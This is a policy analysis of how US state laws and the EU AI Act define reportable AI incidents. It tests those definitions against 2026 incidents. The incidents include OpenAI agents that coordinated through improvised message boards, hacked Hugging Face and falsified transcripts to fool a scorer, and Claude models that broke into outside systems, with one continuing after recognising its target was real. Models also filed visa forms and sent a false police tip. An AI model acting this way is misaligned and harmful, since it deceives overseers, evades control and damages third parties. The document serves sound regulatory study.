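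The July draft avoided the estimate by naming a dangerous event and requiring a report whenever it occurred. A company can usually tell whether someone copied its weights out of secure storage, and it doesn't have to predict what the thief will do next. This approach works only for events that are dangerous often enough to justify a report every time. Theft of weights probably qualifies, but deception in general doesn't, since it ranges from a trivial cover-up in a coding task to a serious attempt to escape monitoring.

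### Closed lists and general clauses

California's list is closed, so a developer has no duty to report an event that isn't one of the four kinds. The list of crimes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is closed too. It names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks, whereas SB 1047 and New York's first act covered conduct that would amount to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Arson isn't on SB 53's list, so if an agent running a factory deliberately started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of equipment, the developer would have to argue about whether this was a cyberattack or an evasion of control.

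Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act instead sets out a fixed list of harms and covers any malfunction that leads to one of them. This is probably more durable, because death, illness and property damage will still be recognisable however models change. Some of the listed harms are vague, though. Companies will find it much harder to recognise an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights than a power cut, especially within days.

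Drafters often add a general clause to a closed list, and SB 1047's covered "other grave harms" comparable to the ones it named. Such a clause covers harms the drafters didn't foresee, but a company can't know in advance which ones. Drafters could keep the clause and still make penalties predictable by attaching ordinary fines only to the closed list. A developer would still have to report other events of similar gravity, but would be penalised for not doing so only if it had recognised the gravity and hidden the event. A company could avoid the penalty by claiming it hadn't recognised the gravity, so the clause would work mainly with companies already inclined to report.

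### Testing and internal use

SB 53 also covers models that have not been released. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. The exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, so if a model escaped from a test and killed someone, the developer would still have to report it.

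The statute is less clear about incidents during training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model that does something dangerous halfway through training may not have reached that threshold yet.

The Code applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model reaches the market. Its glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model, so a provider can't treat such a test version as a separate product. But these terms bind only signatories, and the argument over the July hack showed that people disagree about whether the Act itself covers testing before release.

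Developers often run their strongest models in-house before releasing them, which is a reason to require reports of incidents during internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly noted, when discussing assessments of internal use, that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. But tests are meant to produce failures. A developer that runs thousands of tests for cheating, hacking and lying will find some cases, and having to report every one would discourage testing.

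Under SB 53, whether a model's behavior in a test must be reported depends on what the test was "designed to elicit." A rule based on the test's boundaries would work better. It could exempt all conduct that stays inside the test environment and cover everything that reaches a system or person outside it. A model that attacks a dummy server inside a sealed environment has done what the test was for, and nobody outside needs to know. If it attacks a real server, the test's purpose matters much less, because the server's owners never agreed to take part. Engineers can usually tell from network logs whether a model got out, whereas deciding what a test was designed to elicit means reconstructing its author's intentions.

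This rule would miss cases in which a model deceives its developer without leaving the environment. Such deception might lead the developer to conclude that its other safety tests were worthless. That is a good reason to keep a separate clause on deception, even if its wording stays imprecise.

### Direct and indirect causes

The EU's definition includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The Code also requires a report when a provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model's involvement led to the harm. California uses narrower terms. Loss of control counts only if it is "causing" death or injury, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

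An indirect link matters for AI because models often cause harm through people's actions. If a model gives someone instructions for making a poison and that person kills someone with it, a direct-cause test could exclude the event because the person did the killing. An indirect test would include it, but it would also include much weaker connections. Many millions of people use these models for advice, and some of them will later hurt themselves or others for reasons that have little to do with the advice.

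New York's first act used a test from negligence law to decide when harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer. It counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Courts apply tests like this after months of evidence, but a company would have had to apply it within 72 hours to find out whether it needed to file a short statement. The 2026 text dropped the test.

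A company can decide whether to report an incident without settling who was responsible. The Code records signatories' agreement that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and it leaves the analysis of root causes to a later report. This protection lets a drafter require only a loose causal link for severe harms, such as deaths, and a tighter one for milder harms that occur in large numbers. Officials can discard a report about a death that turns out to be unrelated to the model, but if a company must prove causation before reporting, another person may die while it investigates.

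### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster without anyone being harmed, and near misses happen more often. In a 2000 *BMJ* article, Paul Barach and Stephen Small compared reporting in medicine with reporting in other industries and put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. That frequency matters for frontier AI because a regulator that sees five or six harmful events a year can't say much about which safeguards tend to fail.

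Companies may also describe near misses more candidly, because nobody has been hurt and lawsuits are unlikely. But a report might embarrass a company over something the public would not otherwise have heard about.

The main difficulty is defining a near miss. The Code's glossary describes one as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Suppose a user asks a model for help making a nerve agent and a filter blocks the answer. The filter worked as intended, but a serious incident could have followed if it had failed. Large developers presumably block many such requests every day. If the filter had failed and the model's answer happened to be wrong, most people would call it a near miss. The Code's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases. However, the Code doesn't require signatories to report near misses separately. They include data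 on near misses in a serious incident report when the two seem connected.

The other problem is the number of reports. Applying Barach and Small's range to six harmful incidents a year gives between 18 and 1,800 near misses. One official could read 18 reports in a few days, but 1,800 would mean about seven every working day. That is probably more than a small office could handle, since most would need a reader who understands machine learning. Ratios from other industries may not carry over to AI, and the range is so wide that a legislature would have difficulty using it to set a budget.

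Both problems are smaller if the law names particular near misses instead of defining the whole category. A list might include a model gaining access to the internet from an environment meant to be sealed, someone copying weights out of secure storage, or a developer discovering that its monitoring had been off while a model was running. In each case a safeguard has failed, and the company can check whether the event occurred. A blocked request wouldn't count, because the safeguard held. Aviation regulators use such lists. The list would omit near misses that nobody anticipated, so the law would need a second route for reporting those.

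### A narrow duty with a wide voluntary channel

That second route can be voluntary. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a hybrid system for AI that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted similar advice from Bommasani and colleagues when it explained SB 53. Under a hybrid system, a company must by law report a short list of serious events, and anyone can report anything else that seems worth knowing.

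SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to OES and encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

But California's voluntary channel, though open to a wide range of people, is only for reporting a "critical safety incident", and every report must explain why the event qualifies as one. The form is unlikely to suit a user who sees a model do something alarming that injures nobody. The law's encouragement to developers also covers only critical safety incidents. SB 53 therefore offers no clear way to report near misses, whether voluntarily or as a requirement. The federal agencies' voluntary channels accept them, but those reports don't go to California.

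Confidentiality is a further obstacle to voluntary reporting. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but the exemption might not cover a voluntary report about something less serious. The developer would then have to rely on whatever other protection California law offered. New York's exemption has the same wording. A developer that reports voluntarily might therefore have less protection than one that is legally required to report. Any state that wants voluntary reports should extend the exemption to every report made in good faith, whether or not the event meets the definition.

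A voluntary channel also needs someone to learn from the reports. From January 2028, New York's new office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, so it could use voluntary reports to argue for requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

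## Applying the definitions to the AI incidents of 2026

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported such harm from the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a compliance officer in California mostly has to decide whether a model deceived its developer. In the EU, the officer must check a longer list of harms and also decide whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer hasn't released.

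### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

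According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Over about three days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for its cloud services and messaging platform.

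The first signs came in late May, well before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's own test the next day. The company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

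### The California clauses that require harm

OpenAI's account describes no theft of model weights, and the clause on weights would also need a death or bodily injury.

The agents did two of the three things named in the clause on catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the clause applies only if the catastrophic risk materialises, and the harm fell far short of that level. Arnold and Llerena described the monetary harm as limited and found no physical injury.

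OpenAI treats the hack as a warning that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. That does not make the hack reportable under SB 53's loss-of-control clause, which also requires a death or an injury. The July 2025 draft of the bill would have counted financial loss or property damage. Hugging Face must have spent money on investigating and repairing its systems, so the hack would probably have been reportable under that draft.

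Officials agreed that the enacted law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and an OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Neither statement addresses the deception clause in detail.

### The deception clause, argued both ways

To report under the deception clause, an officer must conclude that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and that its behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

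When Arnold and Llerena worked through these conditions in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, METR reported that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in such tampering. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems on 13 July, which is arguably a deceptive technique too.

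A lawyer arguing that no report was required would point out that wherever METR saw agents reason about falsifying transcripts, their stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, not a human. The falsifications METR found were small tests, though it warns that it could have missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, and the company wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning on these tests, so the agents had little monitoring to subvert.

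On the other side, OpenAI used the scorer to find out what its models could do, and investigators later relied on the same transcripts to work out what had happened. A false entry misleads its readers regardless of the agent's aim. The clause also covers techniques used "to subvert" controls, which seems to include attempts that fail.

Readers disagree about SB 53's exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports their reading because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. An officer could argue that a hacking test is meant to elicit attempts to get past controls, but OpenAI had asked its agents to get past the target software's controls, not OpenAI's own.

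Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and a hack with limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths. Some of the best evidence for the opposite view comes from OpenAI. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents can now defeat technical safeguards, coordinate without permission and take dangerous actions without being told to. That is close to the statute's description of a catastrophic risk.

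But the clause requires a model to deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, and the most alarming part of the July incident was the hacking, not the deception. Agents that falsify a few log entries show that developers can't fully trust their records, but SB 53 gives no baseline for judging whether this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

An officer could defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it. The agents' conduct probably meets the conditions on deception and type of test, but the case that it doesn't meet the condition on risk is somewhat stronger than the case that it does. A cautious officer might file anyway, since the report can be short and the state keeps it confidential, but a company that expects lawsuits might not.

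The officer would also have had to decide before all the evidence was available. OpenAI traced the attack to its test on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on 4 August. METR's team returned to OpenAI's offices twice after that date to examine more data, and published its findings on 26 August. Snow testified on 10 August, 16 days before the public learned about the falsified transcripts.

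### Whether the AI Act reaches an unreleased model

The hack is easy to classify under the EU's Code of Practice because an attack on another company's servers is a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, and OpenAI has signed it. OpenAI notified the AI Office. But under the Act, an officer would have to decide whether compromised servers and stolen credentials amount to serious harm to property, and then whether the Act covers the model.

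This second question arises because, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development of models before a company places them on the market, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and attacks real systems. One could call that real-world testing, although nobody planned it as such.

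The case against coverage is strongest for the internal model that drove the attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a provider as a company that places a general-purpose model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, reads these definitions together, and on that reading the duty to report serious incidents begins only when the model goes on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the model an internal-only "prototype that was not intended for release", which is close to the Act's wording for the models it excludes.

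Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, while warning that it may not cover future ones. One possible basis for that conclusion is that GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI can't describe that model as a prototype it never meant to release. If a later incident involved only an internal prototype, the AI Office couldn't base a reporting duty on a released model, even if the damage were greater. The Act would then require the least reporting from developers that do their riskiest testing on unreleased models.

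Others dispute the Act's reach or want it clarified. Küsters thinks the July hack probably fell outside the Act, and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. Uuk argues from the law's purpose and Zhang from its definitions, and a court would have to choose between the two arguments.

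The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He added that if the exemption covers escapes from testing, the Act needs updating.

An officer can't infer much from OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office, because a company may report an incident out of caution or because the victim has already made it public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, describes the documents that both companies gave the Office as voluntary disclosures. The Office found them insufficient and asked for more.

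### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents filled it with posts in May, using it as a message board. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, counted roughly 17,000 posts, and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

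OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment like others it had already published, and Hugging Face as a conventional security incident.

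California's SB 53 did not require a report. Nobody was injured, and the agents left their messages on a public page, so they weren't really hiding them from their developer. The posts may have evaded OpenAI's limits on communication between agents, but SB 53 counts such evasion only when it involves deception or leads to harm.

The EU's definition doesn't fit well either. The Next Web points out that OpenAI was wrong to suggest that no reporting standard existed, because it had signed the Code of Practice, which contains one. But a dormant wiki full of agents' posts isn't clearly a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property. An officer could reasonably have decided that no report was due.

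That decision would have left the AI Office without a useful warning. OpenAI's investigation found that unauthorised message boards were central to the Hugging Face incident because they let agents pool their discoveries. In the wiki case, agents had done the same thing on someone else's website about two months earlier. Even a law requiring reports of near misses would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the connection in time, and in early July its security leaders had not understood the signs in their own systems.

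Another article from The Next Web says OpenAI filed an EU incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says it filed none. Euractiv's version is probably right, since it fits OpenAI's explanation that the company had handled the wiki as a research finding.

### RubyGems

Independent researchers also uncovered the RubyGems incident, in September. They reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages, and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

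A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, having reported only the worst of its known cases.

An officer who accepted OpenAI's version would have nothing to report. In the researchers' version, the agents attempted an attack, which is a serious incident under Article 3(49) only if it led to one of the listed harms. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might cover an attempt, depending on how far it got. Better-drafted definitions would not have settled this case, because the company and the researchers disagree about what the agents did. California's reporting requirement did not apply under either version, since neither includes an injury or an attempt to mislead OpenAI.

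A few days after the RubyGems findings, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary commitment to investigate and disclose such behaviour. With it came six reports of unexpected or worrying conduct from the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed these under its own policy, which it can change at any time.

### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, three in all. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied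 the test environment.

The models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's network. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

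Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, the organisations might never have found out.

None of this meets California's definition. Anthropic found no case in which Claude deliberately tried to escape from its test environment, and nothing in its account suggests that the models hid anything from the company. Mythos 5's package deceived strangers on the internet, but SB 53 covers only deception aimed at the developer.

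In the EU, the Code's cyberattack category covers break-ins like these. The Act's exemption for testing might still apply, although the argument for it is weaker here than for OpenAI's internal prototype. Anthropic has released both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so an officer would need to know whether each test took place before or after release. Anthropic did notify the Commission.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In September, after a closer look, it identified two recurring alignment problems. One was "biased reasoning", a tendency for Claude to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. If a law had required reports only of misalignment, Anthropic's answer on whether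 it had to report the incidents might have changed from no to yes in six weeks, even though the break-ins were not in doubt after the first few days.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a related incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. SB 53 places the reporting duty on the developer, who may learn of such an incident only if the tester chooses to mention it.

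### Visa forms and a police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data access, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It judged these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact".

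The 20 visa applications count as sensitive forms. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the models submitted them to the State Department's website after practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August, and reports that the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

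An officer would quickly conclude that California's reporting trigger was not met, because a false statement to the police, though deceptive, does not deceive the model's developer. In the EU, the nearest category is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the police had arrested somebody because of the tip, the officer would have faced a difficult decision, but nobody has reported an arrest. Incomplete visa forms that no official processed are far from any of the listed harms.

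The White House demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour by agents after learning of 20 harmless forms, but no state had required a report of the break-ins at Hugging Face. The state laws mostly base reporting on damage, and one explanation for the difference is that officials also care about how a model behaves.

### Meta

Meta has also publicised an incident, which Huxiu says involved its Muse Spark model during an evaluation. Mission Local includes it among those in which frontier models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and says that SB 53 didn't cover it.

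The analysis is the same as for Anthropic's break-ins. An officer at Meta would have had to report the incident in California only if it had injured someone or the model had misled Meta itself in a way that showed catastrophic risk. In the EU, unauthorised access to an outside system would fall under the Code's category of cyberattacks if it was serious enough. A company that had not signed the Code would have to consider only the Act, and so would face the unresolved question about testing before release.

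### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the hack

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

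SB 1047 listed four ways an incident could qualify, and the hack fits two of them, so Wiener is right that there was more than one route. The agents acted autonomously in ways nobody had requested, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly. The bill also did not require an injury, the condition that excludes the hack from most of SB 53.

Each route also required that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the hack revealed an existing danger without increasing it, and that a limited theft of data from one company fell far short of $500 million in damage. One could reply that agents that steal working credentials and share attack methods make the world a little less safe, and that OpenAI itself has described the incident as a warning.

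Wiener's claim is probably correct, but the bill's wording would have replaced the argument over deception with one over the word "demonstrably". The company would probably have lost that argument, because a regulator could have cited the company's own description of the incident. Apart from any improvement to the reporting trigger, SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have uncovered the problems observed in May.

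The bill would have been less useful in the other cases. It is hard to argue that posts on a dormant wiki or unfinished visa applications demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties. Mythos 5's malicious package is a closer case, since it spread to systems the model hadn't targeted.

### Where informed readers agreed

California's harm requirements set a clear trigger for reporting. OES, Arnold and Llerena, and the journalists who covered the hack all concluded that the requirements did not apply. But they were easy to apply in 2026 because no case came close to meeting them, and they produced no reports of the events that most alarmed officials.

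The deception clause fails the test because careful readers differ on the exception for evaluations, and reasonable lawyers could differ on each of the other conditions. The main difficulty in the EU is scope. Few commentators on the July hack doubt that breaking into another company is serious, but they disagree about whether the Act covers a model its developer never meant to release. The Commission intends to decide case by case, so a developer can't settle the question in advance.

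GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government testers. Several reporting laws were already in force.

A simpler trigger would have given clearer answers. Suppose a developer had to report whenever its model gained unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company. The Hugging Face hack, Anthropic's three break-ins and Meta's case would all qualify, regardless of whether the models had been released or why they were being tested. The October case in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server probably would too. Whether RubyGems qualified would still depend on disputed facts. The visa forms would not qualify, and the wiki probably wouldn't either if the agents only posted where anyone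 could, so these would need a voluntary channel or another rule. The table's last column applies this trigger.

| Incident | How it came to light | Authorities told | California trigger | EU trigger | Unauthorised access to an outside system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI identified its own agents days later | AI Office | No, according to OES; arguable under the deception clause | Yes under the Code; disputed under the Act | Yes |
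| OpenAI and DSEwiki | Outside researchers | Not the AI Office, according to Euractiv; TNW disagrees | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside researchers | AI Office aware, but no formal report | No | Not on OpenAI's account; arguable on the researchers' | Disputed |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic's review of its own tests | European Commission | No | Yes under the Code; disputed under the Act | Yes |
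| Anthropic's visa forms | Anthropic's own disclosure | White House and the agencies involved | No | No | No |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Meta's own disclosure | None named publicly | No, according to Mission Local | Probably under the Code; disputed under the Act | Yes |

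## Setting deadlines and the contents of a report

Incident reporting rules differ on when a report is due and what it must contain. A developer could have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days to report the same incident in California. California would accept a report of a few sentences, while a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would eventually have to cover nine kinds of information.

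### How long developers have

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline will rarely produce a warning before anyone is hurt, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred.

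The other two states kept the 24-hour rule but shortened the general deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* both set it at 72 hours, a fifth of California's. Under the Illinois act, developers must file with both the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the same day as New York's duties.

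In the EU, the Code of Practice sets the specific deadlines that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves out. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. Setting a shorter deadline for cybersecurity breaches than for deaths makes sense if the deadline depends on how much an authority can still do, since an attack may be spreading to other companies when the report arrives. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which its glossary does not define. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the Act sets limits of two, ten and 15 days.

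Rules in other industries usually allow less time. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, requires a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. American nuclear plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes nuclear power, aviation and frontier AI development together as "security-critical" sectors, but reactor operators watch their instruments day and night, and the NRC has staff on duty to take the call. An hour's notice would achieve little at an agency with no one to read reports outside office hours.

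| Regime | First notice due | Clock runs from | Later reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk to life | Discovery | Optional amendment |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk to life | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Optional amendment |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk to life | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Optional amendment |
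| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| GDPR | 72 hours | Awareness of the breach | Remaining information in phases |
| NIS2 | 24-hour warning, 72-hour notification | Awareness of a significant incident | Final report a month after the notification |
| CIRCIA (rule not final) | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief; the payment | Updates when important facts change |
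| US nuclear plants | 1, 4 or 8 hours | The event, or the declaration of an emergency | Written report within 60 days of discovery |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows that a deadline set in law can have no effect while the rule needed to apply it is unfinished. Congress put a 72-hour limit in the 2022 statute but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define who must report and what. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a better match with other federal reporting rules. A legislature that sets the number of days but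 leaves an agency to define the reporting trigger should therefore include a simple interim trigger that applies until the agency finishes its rule.

### What starts the clock

For a legislature, choosing when a reporting deadline starts is harder than choosing its length. The main options are the event itself, the first suspicion of an incident, its discovery, and the finding that an AI model caused it.

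Counting a deadline from the event gives a date that nobody can manipulate. The nuclear rule does this for most of its four- and eight-hour notices, which is reasonable because a reactor's instruments usually reveal a problem at once. This approach wouldn't work for AI. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. An eight-hour deadline would have expired just after midnight, eight days before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

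Counting the deadline from when a company first suspects an incident produces the earliest reports, but also the most false alarms. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan of many machines for open connections, inside its research systems. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym hacking test, saw that agents were using an internal package server as a message board, and decided that the test could continue. The alert turned out to be an important warning, but companies investigate alerts all the time, and a law that started the deadline at each one would either overwhelm the authority with reports or encourage companies to install fewer alarms.

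California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It could mean learning what happened, or concluding that what happened meets the legal definition of an incident. On the second reading, a company can postpone its deadline by seeking more legal advice before it reaches a conclusion.

Illinois's wording leaves developers less room to delay the deadline. Its 72 hours run from the moment when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that there has been an incident, so the clock can start before anyone at the company has reached that conclusion. New York uses the same test but adds a second one after an "or", the moment when somebody determines that an incident has occurred. A determination normally comes after a reasonable belief, so the second test only gives developers an argument that the later date applies, and New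 York would do better to delete it.

Neither state specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May that the company's security leaders still didn't understand in early July. If any engineer's knowledge counts, the clock starts very early, but if only the legal department's counts, managers have a reason to keep the lawyers uninformed. A workable compromise would start the clock when the facts reach anyone whose job includes responding to security or safety incidents, and would require companies to have a procedure for passing such facts on.

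The Code counts its reporting deadlines from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model". Some such rule is necessary because harm can happen out of the developer's sight. A person's death may be public for months before anyone learns that a chatbot gave them advice, and it would be unfair to treat the developer as late on the day the connection emerges. But the rule also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. To limit this, the European Commission's text of the Code commits signatories to search for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

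The Code is also unclear about how sure the signatory must be before the deadline starts to run. It requires a report when the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but counts the days from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. The sensible reading is that reasonable suspicion counts as awareness, since otherwise the duty to report on suspicion would have no deadline.

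### The Hugging Face dates under each clock

The comparison in the table is based on the assumption that each moment in OpenAI's chronology met the law's trigger for reporting. The 24-hour column covers the NIS2 warning and the American states' rule for imminent danger. The 72-hour column covers New York, Illinois, the GDPR, the NIS2 notification and CIRCIA. The Code's limit for a cybersecurity breach is five days, and California's limit is 15 days.

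| Possible start | Date in 2026 | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
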